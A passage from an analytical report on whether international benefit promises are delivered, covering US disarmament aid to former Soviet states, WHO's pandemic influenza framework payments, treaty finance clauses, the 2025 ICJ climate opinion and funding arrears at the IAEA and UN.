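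In mid-2012 the United States proposed to extend its 1992 umbrella agreement with Russia on mostly the same terms. Russia was much richer by then and could pay for many of the projects itself. Its officials objected to letting American contractors into sensitive military sites when Russians had no similar access to American ones. US contracting rules required the Defense Department to check that recipients were using its equipment properly, so American negotiators could not concede much. In October 2012 Russia indicated that it would let the agreement lapse, which it did in June 2013.

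A narrower arrangement that did not involve Russia's defence ministry replaced it. The two countries stopped working together on dismantling missiles, guarding warheads and destroying chemical weapons. The US Energy Department expected to keep helping to protect Russian nuclear material, but Russia ended most of that work too in late 2014, after seizing Crimea.

### Did the aid cause disarmament?

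American dismantling equipment arrived too late to help Russia make its early cuts in launchers and bombers. In 1995 the Defense Department said its programme had contributed to the elimination of about 630 launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. Russia had eliminated more than 400 of them by July 1994, two months before the first dismantling equipment arrived. By April 1995 it had met the START I limit on launchers and bombers, six years early. When GAO asked the department how many weapons the recipient countries had eliminated with American equipment, officials replied that it might be impossible to say.

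The aid probably mattered more in Russia as the work became harder. Russian officials told the auditors that they lacked the means to transport and dispose of rocket fuel, and that this had once stopped missile dismantling in Kazakhstan for three months. The Defense Department expected its help to bring Russia's later cuts forward by two years.

Kazakhstan also disarmed before it received much American dismantling aid. Russia had removed every warhead from the country by April 1995, and by then the United States had provided less than $50,000 in such aid.

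American officials argued that such comparisons leave out the political effect of promising aid, which can influence a government before any equipment arrives. Ukraine is the best evidence for this. In February 1994, less than three weeks after the Trilateral Statement, its parliament ratified START I again, by 260 votes to 3, and dropped the conditions it had set in November. Money was only part of the reason, since Clinton had also warned Ukraine's president that backing out would damage relations with the United States. But parliament had demanded compensation and help with dismantling, among other things, and it changed its position once the government had secured them.

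Ukraine also needed the aid to carry out its decision. It lacked the equipment to destroy silos, and the United States planned to cover more than 70% of the cost of dismantling Ukraine's missiles and bombers. Ukrainian officials told GAO that the work could not continue without American help.

The chemical weapons programme falls somewhere between these cases. In the mid-1990s Russia had no safe way to destroy its stockpile and estimated that doing so would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. American aid paid for much of the construction of the plant at Shchuch'ye, one of the seven destruction sites. Russia paid for most of the remaining work and continued it after the aid ended. In 2017 international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared.

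## What have manufacturers paid under the pandemic influenza framework?

Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, companies that make influenza vaccines, medicines and tests together owe WHO $28 million a year. By mid-2023 they had paid about 97% of what they owed for 2013 to 2021, though much of it came late. Some have also signed contracts promising WHO part of their output in the next influenza pandemic. Those contracts could be worth far more than the cash, but WHO has not yet had to use them.

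### Why Indonesia stopped sending viruses

WHO has coordinated a network of public influenza laboratories since 1952. Countries send samples to specialised centres, which identify the viruses and prepare "candidate vaccine viruses", strains that grow well enough for factories to make vaccine from them. Before 2011, manufacturers could use these strains without owing anything to the country that supplied the sample.

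By early 2007 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had recently stopped sending virus samples after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. It doubted that it could afford the vaccine or get enough of it. The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) includes an Indonesian account of the dispute, in which the health minister called the system inequitable because vaccines made from poor countries' samples were less likely to reach people in those countries.

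Indonesia also had a legal argument, because the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises a country's authority over its genetic resources and calls for the benefits of their use to be shared fairly. Critics replied that a virus is a shared threat and that withholding samples could delay a vaccine for everyone, including Indonesians. According to People's Health Movement (2018), a campaign network sympathetic to Indonesia, the dispute reached its peak at the 2007 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members. The Assembly passed a resolution that for the first time linked virus sharing to vaccines and other benefits.

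Four years of negotiation followed. The 2009 influenza pandemic strengthened the developing countries' case because rich governments had reserved most of the early vaccine. WHO had to rely on donations, and many of the 78 million doses it sent to poorer countries arrived after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

### Viruses in exchange for benefits

The Assembly adopted the Framework unanimously in May 2011. In WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), members commit to sharing viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". Governments "should" quickly send samples from every human case of an influenza virus with pandemic potential, "as feasible". A government that sends a sample agrees that WHO's laboratories may pass it on to others, including companies, under standard contracts. The Framework does not apply to seasonal influenza or other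 diseases.

In return, manufacturers owe an annual cash sum, called the partnership contribution, and those that receive virus material sign a legally binding contract to supply products or licences in a pandemic. The Framework itself is not legally binding, because the Assembly adopted it under the article of WHO's constitution that covers recommendations.

Virus sharing has remained incomplete despite the benefits. In 2022, only four of the seven countries with human cases of animal influenza (57%) shared viruses with the network, down from 80% the year before. With so few countries, one or two unusable samples could account for much of the drop.

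### How WHO divides the bill

The Framework sets the total contribution at half the running costs of the laboratory network. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, which gives the figure of $28 million. WHO spends most of the money on helping countries prepare rather than on running the laboratories, most of which governments still fund.

The framework did not say how much each company should pay. It left the amounts to WHO's Director-General and an expert Advisory Group, who had to work with industry to set them, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Group To Consult On Pandemic Flu Framework In Lead-Up To Assembly* (2012). Companies paid voluntarily in 2012 while this work went on.

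To find the companies that owe money, WHO sends out a questionnaire each year. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, it goes to existing payers, to companies and institutions that do influenza research, and to everyone listed as a recipient in the database that tracks virus shipments. WHO then divides the total mainly by influenza sales and sends the invoices. In its simplest form the calculation is:

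company's share = $28 million × company's influenza sales ÷ all payers' influenza sales

Suppose the contributing manufacturers together sell $5 billion of influenza products a year and one of them sells $400 million. Its share is 8%, so it owes $2.24 million, or 0.56% of its influenza sales. WHO also considers a manufacturer's "nature", so actual payments may not be exactly proportional to sales.

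Because the total is fixed, each company's bill depends on the other companies' sales as well as its own. If everyone's sales doubled, the company would still owe $2.24 million, which would be 0.28% of its sales. If a rival with $1.5 billion in sales left the influenza business, the company's bill would rise to $3.2 million. Companies that pay therefore have reason to want WHO to find every other company that uses the network.

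### Paid, but often late

WHO's progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023) gives the percentage of each year's contribution that had arrived by 30 June 2023. The dollar amounts below are those rounded percentages of $28 million.

| Year | Due ($ million) | Share received | Received ($ million) | Outstanding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | 99% | 27.7 | 0.3 |
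| 2014 | 28 | 97% | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| 2015 | 28 | 98% | 27.4 | 0.6 |
| 2016 | 28 | 97% | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| 2017 | 28 | 97% | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| 2018 | 28 | 97% | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| 2019 | 28 | 97% | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| 2020 | 28 | 98% | 27.4 | 0.6 |
| 2021 | 28 | 97% | 27.2 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | 28 | 68% | 19.0 | 9.0 |

Arrears for 2013 to 2021 came to only about $6.4 million, even though those years included the Covid-19 pandemic. Payments fall short by a similarly small amount almost every year, perhaps because a few companies regularly dispute or ignore their bills.

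The low figure for 2022 mostly reflects slow payment. WHO received 55% of the 2021 contribution during 2021, but had 97% by mid-2023. For 2022, companies paid 52% within the year and another 16% in the next six months. WHO aims to collect 100% within the year, but its own timetable made that harder at least in 2023, when it sent the invoices at the end of June.

Companies had paid $282.9 million by mid-2023, including voluntary payments from 2012 of about $18 million, a figure derived by subtraction. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total at $350 million. If that total runs to the end of 2025, then excluding the 2012 payments, companies had paid about $332 million of the $364 million due since 2013, or 91%. About $14 million of the $32 million gap could be 2025 bills that companies would pay in 2026. The remaining $18 million or so would then be older debt. That is more than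 the $15 million outstanding in mid-2023, but the $350 million total is too rounded to show clearly that unpaid debt has grown.

### What the money bought

Most of the contribution pays for projects in countries with weak defences against influenza. WHO reserves part of the rest for a pandemic and spends a smaller part on running the Framework, including negotiating the supply contracts. The reserved share was 30% until 2017, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*.

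In the first 18 months of a two-year budget, to June 2023, WHO spent $18.3 million on preparedness, or 61% of the budget. Two thirds of the spending went to laboratories and surveillance. During those months, 83 countries took part in laboratory training. A WHO fund that covers shipping helped 104 countries send 328 consignments of viruses or patient samples to specialised centres, so some of the benefit money supports the virus sharing it is meant to reward. WHO also recognised new national influenza centres in Bhutan and the Maldives.

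Other results were mixed. By the end of 2022, all 48 countries that received help with regulation had a procedure for approving pandemic products, up from 41 a year earlier. But only 37 of the 65 countries that received help with pandemic plans had written or updated one, the same number as in 2021. Governments and other donors also pay for much of this work, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from the companies' money.

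By 2026 the programme had supported 86 countries. Egypt's drug regulator says the programme helped it become the first in Africa to reach WHO's maturity level 3 for both medicines and vaccines. WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026) describes preparedness work in North Korea, which many other donors avoid.

### What happens if a company doesn't pay?

WHO has little legal power to make a company pay its invoice. The charge is based on a non-binding resolution among governments, and the Framework sets no fine or interest for late payment.

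WHO controls access to the network's viruses, which the companies want, but withholding them from a vaccine manufacturer could reduce the supply of vaccine in a pandemic. Most manufacturers earn their regular influenza income from seasonal vaccines, and the Framework does not cover seasonal viruses, so WHO cannot easily use those as leverage either. A company that works from published genetic data may not need a sample.

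Companies mostly pay anyway. The sums are small relative to their sales, and vaccine makers depend on the network's advice twice a year, when WHO recommends strains for the seasonal vaccine. A company that refused would also risk its reputation with health ministries, which are among its main customers. These pressures are probably weaker for a small diagnostics firm that sells little to governments.

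### The vaccines WHO has reserved

A company outside the network that wants virus material must sign a supply contract called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral medicines must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate part of its pandemic production to WHO, reserve part for WHO to buy at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Makers of diagnostic tests and other products choose one. Universities and research institutes also sign, but they only have to consider offering something.

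WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts, but by the end of 2022 only 14 of the 32 vaccine and antiviral makers it tracks had signed. That share, 44%, was the same as a year earlier and below WHO's target of 50% for 2023. The signatories evidently include the largest producers, since WHO estimated in 2023 that it had secured about 10% of future pandemic vaccine production, or more than 420 million doses. It now puts the share at about 11% and says it has also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

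If each person needed two doses, as people often do against a virus new to them, 420 million doses would protect 210 million people, or less than 3% of the world's population. That might cover many health workers in poorer countries, but not much of the general population. The vaccine commitments also apply to production in "real time", so WHO should receive its share as the doses leave the factory, not after richer customers have theirs.

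No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so nobody has had to honour the contracts. Covid-19 did not test them because the Framework covers only influenza, but it showed that governments may block vaccine exports in a pandemic. In 2021 India halted most vaccine exports during a severe wave of infections, and Italy blocked a shipment to Australia. WHO's contracts bind manufacturers but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. WHO could take legal action against a company that failed to deliver, but a ruling would probably come too late to help in that pandemic.

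WHO would also need money to buy the reserved doses and deliver the donated ones. Its pandemic reserve held $76.7 million in mid-2023, about 18 cents for each of the 420 million doses. Most of the cost would fall on recipient governments or donors, who would have to find the money during an emergency.

### A total that has not grown

The contribution is still $28 million a year, but US consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025, so it is now worth about $20 million in 2012 dollars. The Framework lets the contribution change with the network's running costs, so it could have risen. If those costs had risen only as fast as US prices since 2010, half of them would have been about $42 million in 2025.

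Critics of the fixed total object that companies pay no more when their sales grow or when the network takes on more work. WHO's Advisory Group discussed both the level of the contribution and the formula in March 2023. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) accepts that the funds are limited and says they supplement other money and help attract more. Industry has supported the general arrangement. IFPMA, the international federation of drug makers, welcomed the 2011 agreement as recognising "a shared responsibility", which is compatible with the companies' view that governments should pay much of the cost. A fixed total also lets WHO plan its projects and companies know roughly what they will owe.

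### Vaccines made without a sample

A more serious weakness is the treatment of genetic sequence data, the written-out genetic code of a virus. The supply contracts apply to "biological materials", which the Framework defines as patient samples, viruses and their extracted genetic material. This definition does not include genetic sequences, which the Framework defines separately. IP-Watch's *WHO Advisory Group On Flu Preparedness Hears Comments, Addresses New Genetics Issue* (2015) reported that laboratories could already make a candidate vaccine virus from sequence data alone. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine without a sample, within days of the virus's sequence being published.

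A company that made influenza vaccine from sequence data alone could avoid the supply contract, because it would never receive biological material. It might still owe the annual contribution, because WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, a guide to the system, describes manufacturers as contributing in exchange for both viruses and "associated data". If more companies switched to sequence data, WHO could therefore keep collecting its $28 million while the share of vaccine production under contract fell.

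Many developing countries and campaigners want the same obligations to apply to sequence data as to samples. Manufacturers argue that scientists need sequences immediately and without conditions, and that negotiating over each use would delay vaccines. Tracing which of many published sequences went into a product would also be difficult. WHO's Advisory Group set up two technical working groups to study the question, and an independent review considered it in 2016.

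Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* (2018) notes that that review also considered the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Some countries' laws under the Protocol could require separate permission before a laboratory sends a virus abroad, which would slow the rapid sharing that the Framework is meant to encourage.

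In 2019 the Assembly closed a smaller gap by extending the supply contracts to manufacturers that have another organisation handle the virus for them, but it left the definition of biological materials unchanged. The treatment of sequence data also matters for the Pandemic Agreement, whose annex on sharing pathogens and benefits was still under negotiation in May 2026, according to WHO (2026).

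## Does precise legal wording make delivery more likely?

A clause can be legally binding or precisely worded without being both. The influenza framework is not legally binding, but companies have paid about 97% of their bills for 2013 to 2021. The Paris Agreement binds developed countries to provide climate finance, but no one can tell from its text how much each country owes.

Six questions show how exact a benefit clause is:

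- Who must act? A list of payers is more exact than "developed countries", and if the clause says "jointly", no single country owes any particular part.
- What verb binds them? "Shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation. "Undertake to facilitate" is a duty to help something happen, which is less than a duty to pay for it.
- How much? The clause can give a sum, a formula or a type of cost that someone can calculate.
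- By when? Without a date, a payer is never late.
- Who decides? Someone has to settle which costs count and whether a payment was large enough.
- What follows from failure? The answer may be a penalty, a review, relief for the recipient, or nothing.

Political scientists use similar categories. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on obligation (whether the rules bind), precision (how clearly the rules define the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party interprets and applies the rules).

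| Clause | Who must act | Verb | How much | By when | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV (1968) | All parties; those "in a position to do so" | "undertake to facilitate"; "shall also co-operate" | "fullest possible exchange" | No date | Each supplier | Nothing specified |
| Montreal Protocol, Articles 5 and 10 (amended 1990) | Parties outside Article 5, on the UN scale | "shall meet"; "shall be financed by" | "all agreed incremental costs" | Each funding period | The parties and the Executive Committee | Recipient can report inadequate support; no stated penalty for donors |
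| UN climate convention, Articles 4.3 and 4.7 (1992) | Listed developed countries | "shall provide" | "agreed full incremental costs" | No date | Recipient and funding body | Recipients' performance "will depend" on finance; no procedure |
| Biodiversity Convention, Article 20 (1992) | Developed countries | "shall provide" | "agreed full incremental costs" | No date | Recipient and funding body | Same as the climate convention |
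| Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Developed countries "jointly" | "commit to a goal" | $100 billion a year | 2020 | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Influenza framework (2011) | Manufacturers that use WHO's network | "will make" | Half the network's running costs | Every year | WHO's Director-General, with the Advisory Group | No stated penalty |
| Paris Agreement, Article 9 (2015) | Developed countries | "shall provide" | No amount | No date for payment; reports every two years | Each donor | A committee can pursue missing reports, but not missing money |

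The ozone treaty's clause is the most exact in the table, yet it contains no dollar figure. UNEP's *Article 10* leaves the parties to decide the budget for each funding period and each donor's percentage of it. The IAEA's General Conference similarly sets a yearly target for nuclear assistance and suggests shares, although Article IV does not call for this. A treaty that omits the amount can therefore still lead to exact requests for payment if some body has the job of making them.

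Three of the clauses cover only "agreed" costs, which protects donors. If the ozone fund had to meet all incremental costs, recipients could drive up the total. But the fund does not have to cover a cost unless its Executive Committee accepts it, and donors hold half the seats on that committee.

A firm verb can also introduce a weak duty. Under Article IV, parties "shall" contribute to peaceful nuclear development only if they are in a position to do so, and each largely judges that for itself. In the Copenhagen Accord, developed countries "commit" only to a goal, and the conference merely "took note" of the Accord because several governments objected. The Cancún decision of 2010 formally repeated the goal but did not make it a treaty obligation.

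### Do donors have to pay the ozone fund?

Governments have disagreed even about whether contributions to the ozone treaty's fund are binding. Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, reports that the United States argued that they were not a legal obligation. In 1992 the parties considered a list of examples of non-compliance that included failure to pay into the fund, but they did not adopt it, mainly because they could not agree on whether contributions were binding.

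Duval thinks the American position was wrong. Under Article 10, the fund "shall be financed by contributions from" the donors, while contributions by other parties "shall be encouraged". The difference in wording would make little sense if both kinds of contribution were optional. The argument is strong, but winning it would not have helped recipients much, because the treaty sets no penalty for a donor that fails to pay.

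Under the general law of treaties, a country can also suspend a treaty in its relations with a party that has seriously broken it. Duval points out that the suspension would apply only between those two countries. This remedy is nearly useless for ozone, because a country cannot release CFCs that harm only the donor that failed to pay.

### Three treaties with nearly the same condition

The ozone, climate and biodiversity treaties are the closest comparison available. Governments agreed on the ozone treaty's financial terms in 1990 and on the other two treaties in 1992, and largely the same countries were to pay. All three treaties link what developing countries do to what they receive. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries' implementation of the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on technology transfer (UNEP, *Article 5*). Article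 4.7 of the climate convention and Article 20 of the Biodiversity Convention contain almost the same provision for their own commitments.

Lawyers can read such a sentence as a condition, so that a country that receives too little no longer has to comply. They can also read it as a prediction that such a country will do less, although it must still comply. "Will depend" fits both readings, which probably made the sentence easier for donors and recipients to accept.

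Only the ozone treaty adds rules for carrying out the promise of financial support. It bases contributions on the UN scale of assessments and sets out what a country can do when support falls short. The climate convention refers to the importance of "appropriate burden sharing" but gives no formula.

### How a country can report inadequate support

A developing country can notify the Ozone Secretariat in writing, at any time, that it cannot meet a limit because finance or technology transfer has been inadequate. It must first have "taken all practicable steps" to comply. The secretariat immediately sends the notice to the other parties, who consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action". Until that meeting, nobody can invoke the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country.

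Suppose a country gives notice in February that it will miss a limit because the fund has delayed an instalment, and the parties meet in November. The country is protected for those nine months. The parties could then allow it more time, ask the fund to pay sooner or reject its claim. If they cannot reach consensus, any decision needs the same double majority as the fund's budget, so donors can block extra money and recipients can block criticism of the country. If the meeting decides nothing, the protection seems to end, because extending it also requires a decision.

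Duval describes the procedure as a way to "escape the penalties of noncompliance". This somewhat overstates the protection, which is temporary and leaves the limit in force. The procedure guarantees the country a hearing but no money.

No country appears to have used the Montreal Protocol's provision for developing countries to claim inadequate support. But the early record is weak evidence, because developing countries' first limits on CFCs did not apply until 1999. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the first formal submissions about non-compliance came in 1995 and concerned Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. None was a developing country under Article 5 of the protocol, so none could have made such a claim. Since 1999 many developing countries have exceeded a limit, and the parties have usually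 followed the ordinary non-compliance procedure and agreed a plan for each country to return to compliance.

One likely reason is that the ordinary procedure is mild. According to Victor, the committee that runs it tries to help countries comply rather than assign blame, and it can only make recommendations to the full meeting. A country therefore gains little by shielding itself from the procedure. Claiming inadequate support would also invite other governments to ask whether the country had taken all practicable steps. India applied pressure more directly in 1994 by threatening to leave the treaty unless donors paid.

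The procedure may still have encouraged donors to pay, since any recipient could put a donor's arrears on the agenda, but there is no way to measure this. There is better evidence that donors' money influenced recipients. The committee helped make funding conditional on countries reporting their baseline data, and Victor reports that a threat to withdraw Mauritania's funding produced almost immediate results.

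### The 2025 court opinion on climate finance

The climate convention has no such procedure, but in July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe under climate law. Advisory opinions are not binding, though they carry considerable authority. The court found that Article 9 of the Paris Agreement legally obliges developed countries to provide financial resources, because the article uses the word "shall". It read the article as restating the duty in Article 4.3 of the convention. It also found that developed countries have a binding duty to report the finance they expect to provide.

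The court acknowledged that the Paris Agreement specifies no amount of finance, but held that countries must provide it "in a manner and at a level that allows for the achievement of" the agreement's objectives, including its temperature goal. That level depends partly on developed countries' capacity and developing countries' needs. A rich country would therefore find it hard to argue that a token payment is enough.

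But the court treated finance as part of a wider duty to cooperate, which it called an obligation of conduct. Such an obligation requires a state to use all the means at its disposal, but not to succeed. The court left the adequacy of current finance to be assessed case by case, under the principle of good faith. States can also choose how to cooperate. Some participants had raised debt relief, for example, but the court saw no need to favour one form of help over another.

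The court set no total, no national shares and no minimum for grants. Its opinion would be most useful against a wealthy country that stopped paying altogether. It would be much harder to use against one that paid half of what researchers consider its fair share, because the court did not endorse any formula for calculating fair shares.

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Pays?* (2026), Haidy Ahmed, who worked on the case for Egypt, argues that the judges should have gone further by holding that inadequate finance does not count as compliance and by using UN estimates of need to help define "adequate". She also criticizes them for mentioning Article 4.7 only in brackets and not explaining how finance affects developing countries' own obligations.

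The complaint about Article 4.7 is the stronger one, because whether a country that receives too little finance must still comply depends on the meaning of words that governments did agree on. They had refused for decades to agree on a formula for climate finance, and a court that supplied one would have been writing the treaty for them. The court found that all parties have binding duties to limit emissions, which suggests that those duties do not simply lapse when finance falls short, but it did not address the point directly.

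### A number without payers

The $100 billion goal has a number and a date but little legal force, the reverse of the Paris article. Because the goal had a number, the OECD could report a shortfall for 2020, whereas nobody can calculate one under Article 4.3 or Article 9. Campaigners and developing countries could point to a missed target instead of arguing about what "adequate" means.

Because the goal was joint, however, the OECD could not say which countries had fallen short. ODI's fair shares could not settle that question, because no government had accepted them. The United States could correctly reply that it had never promised its share.

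The goal was also less exact than its round figure suggests. Agreed rules for counting loans and private investment would have removed most of the difference between the OECD's total and Oxfam's, whatever amount was promised.

### Do governments write down only what they mean to pay?

Exact wording and delivery go together to some extent, but exact wording is not enough to secure a benefit and is not always necessary. The ozone and influenza clauses identify the payers and give a basis for calculating what they owe, and most of that money arrived. The $100 billion climate finance goal was reached late, and only on a generous count. However, Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an exact rule on price and delivered nothing, while the United States spent billions of dollars on disarmament aid that no treaty required.

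Even when precisely worded promises are delivered, the wording may not be the cause, since governments may be exact only about sums they already intend to pay. Research on the International Monetary Fund shows how hard this is to rule out. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that accepted the fund's rule against restricting payments for trade were less likely to impose restrictions later. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments tended to accept the rule once they were already able and willing to follow it, and found a much smaller effect after allowing for this. In a reply the same year, Simmons and Hopkins compared similar countries and still found an effect.

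The ozone treaty's history mostly fits this explanation. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), which its executive director put to the negotiators in London, proposed only a three-year interim arrangement. The parties made the fund permanent in 1992, after they had some idea what it would cost. According to Duval, donors also worked hard to keep the fund from becoming a precedent. Article 10 ends with the provision that the mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental problems.

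Two years after London, largely the same donors promised to meet "agreed full incremental costs" for climate and biodiversity but did not accept a scale of contributions. When the United Kingdom ratified the Biodiversity Convention, it declared that nothing in the finance articles allowed the parties to decide the size of any country's contribution. Donors clearly knew how to write an exact clause but avoided one where the bill could have been far larger.

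Intentions do not fully explain delivery. Several former Soviet states were billed under the same formula as Germany and Japan but fell behind on their payments to the ozone fund, so an exact bill did not ensure payment. The influenza framework is better evidence that exact wording helps. Governments wrote the clause but companies receive the bills, so the wording did not simply record what the payers already planned to do. This evidence is still limited, because manufacturers helped shape the arrangement, welcomed it and need the viruses.

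The 1987 version of the ozone treaty promised assistance in general terms and, as Duval notes, provided no mechanism for delivering it. China and India had strong reservations and did not join until after the 1990 amendment. Money began to flow in 1991. But the amendment introduced the exact wording, the fund and the contribution scale together, so we cannot tell from this sequence which of them made the difference.

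### Does exact wording reduce the sum?

Another objection is that precise wording can lead governments to promise less. A finance ministry may accept a large global goal without much argument but will bargain hard over a specific amount that its own country must pay. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, describes a similar trade-off, in which governments that accept legally binding rules or close monitoring often commit to less in return.

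The precisely worded promises are the small ones. Influenza manufacturers owe $28 million a year, and new contributions to the ozone fund were $175 million a year in 2024–2026. If governments had used the ozone formula to divide the $100 billion climate finance goal, the United States would have owed $22 billion a year, about 570 times its ozone contribution, and Germany would have owed $10.4 billion.

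Those shares are not absurd, since by ODI's count the United States provided most of its share in 2023 and Germany provided more than its share. But ODI counts loans in full, whereas the ozone fund mostly asks for cash or promissory notes, and the US Congress would be very unlikely to approve $22 billion a year on those terms. If the negotiators at Copenhagen had insisted on national shares, they would probably have agreed on a much smaller total or none at all.

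Relative to estimated need, the ozone promise looks larger than the climate promise. The ozone budget for 2027–2029 covers 41% to 57% of the funding the expert panel estimated was needed. The finance decision that governments adopted in 2024 puts climate needs at $455 billion to $584 billion a year, based on developing countries' own plans, and the promised $100 billion is 17% to 22% of that. The comparison is rough because the ozone panel counts only incremental costs, by a method the parties chose, while the climate figures come from the recipients and may include costs they would pay themselves. Still, it doesn't suggest that exact wording made the ozone promise unusually small for the problem. It seems more likely that donors accepted both a formula and a fairly large share of the cost because the ozone problem was cheap enough to solve and its costs were predictable enough.

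Exact wording probably makes little difference when a government is determined to pay or unable to, but it may matter more when a government is undecided. A ministry that receives a bill for a stated sum has to pay it, dispute it or be seen to ignore it. Under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, however, it can reduce its contribution and still claim to be meeting its obligations.

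## Are assessed contributions paid more reliably than voluntary ones?

Governments can fail to pay an assessed contribution or pay it months late. If they have agreed on too small a total, they can also pay on time and still leave the work underfunded. These failures need to be measured separately, because a body can avoid one and suffer badly from another.

Members eventually pay most assessed contributions. But they have paid some voluntary contributions just as reliably when each payer had a suggested share. In 2025, the IAEA's voluntary fund came closer to its target than the agency's assessed budget did.

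### Two budgets at one agency

The IAEA allows the closest comparison because the same governments fund its assessed regular budget and its voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund. In 2024, members paid 97% of that year's assessed contributions, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025), and 95% of the voluntary fund's target.

| | Assessed regular budget | Voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund |
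|---|---|---|
| Amount for 2024 | €423 million | €96 million |
| Growth from 2023 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Paid for 2024 | 97% | 95% |
| Paid for 2025 | at most about 83% | 99.6% |

The 83% is an estimate. At the end of 2024, members owed the regular budget €48.8 million for that year and earlier ones. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), which comments on the 2025 accounts, puts the total at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. Even if members had paid none of the older debt, at least €75 million of this would be for 2025, more than a sixth of that year's assessment.

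An automated news summary by AllMind gives a higher figure, roughly €135 million overdue in late 2025. The figure is second-hand but plausible, since members could have paid €11 million of it before the agency closed its accounts.

Late payment hurt the agency more than these percentages suggest. In November 2025, Grossi told the Board of a "serious liquidity situation", although all EU members had paid in full by then, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In June 2026, he warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest payers, had not yet paid for 2026, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency spends about €35 million a month from its regular budget, but the working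 capital fund, its reserve for such delays, holds only about €15 million.

The voluntary fund receives money late too. By the end of October 2025 it had €70.6 million, or 72% of its target, according to AllMind. But late payments to this fund are less disruptive, because the agency can postpone training courses more easily than inspectors' salaries.

The United States and China supply 45% of the regular budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to two former officials in the Korea Times article *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. But the voluntary fund could hardly have reached 99.6% in 2025 without the American share of about 25%, so the United States seems to have paid its voluntary share while delaying its assessed dues. One likely reason is that the voluntary share is much smaller. It also comes from a separate account in the US budget, whereas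 assessed dues to the IAEA come from the same account as American dues to the UN.

Voluntary contributions without suggested shares were less steady. The agency's total voluntary cash contributions fell by 11% in 2024, from €280.3 million to €248.4 million, although payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund barely changed. Contributions for assistance to Ukraine fell by €23.2 million and those for Rays of Hope, the cancer initiative, by €10.6 million. Some of the decline may be harmless, since a donor that pays for a large project one year need not pay for it again the next.

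### One large debtor at the UN

More than 150 of the UN's 193 members paid their 2025 regular budget dues in full, a larger proportion than the 111 of 177 IAEA members that paid their full voluntary share in 2024. Compulsory dues may therefore get more of the smaller contributors to pay. But unpaid dues reached a record $1.57 billion by the end of 2025, more than twice the figure a year earlier, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026).

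The United States owed nearly all of this. In January 2026 it owed the regular budget $2.19 billion. That included $759 million for its 22% share of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026, so about $1.43 billion was older debt, roughly nine tenths of what all members had owed at the end of 2025. The next largest debtor, Venezuela, owed $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026).

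On 1 July 2026 the UN's controller said the organization had no cash to operate beyond August. By then the United States owed about $2 billion and China about $430 million, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). China owed nothing from earlier years and had already paid more than a third of its 2026 share of about $690 million. It usually pays in instalments during the year. The American debt went back to 2024. In August, Washington was preparing to pay $725 million, less than a fifth of the more than $4 billion that the UN said the United States owed in total, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. The US government says it owes much less.

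A refund rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit its members for any unspent part of its budget, even if it had underspent only because some of them had not paid. Suppose it had a budget of $100 million, received $80 million and cut its spending to match. It would owe members a $20 million credit against later bills, although it never received that money. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial.

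Even dependable governments often pay late. The Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) lists what its largest contributors still owed on 31 August 2026. The United Kingdom had paid nothing for 2026. Germany and France had paid the part of their dues set in dollars but almost none of the part set in euros. Japan had paid in full. Of the six largest contributors, only the United States still owed money from earlier years: $90 million and €58 million.

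### The tobacco treaty drops the word "voluntary"

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which has 183 parties, provides a rare before-and-after comparison. The parties have always divided its budget among themselves according to a scale. They called the shares "voluntary assessed contributions" until 2016, when they dropped the word "voluntary". A later draft decision describes the contributions as mandatory.

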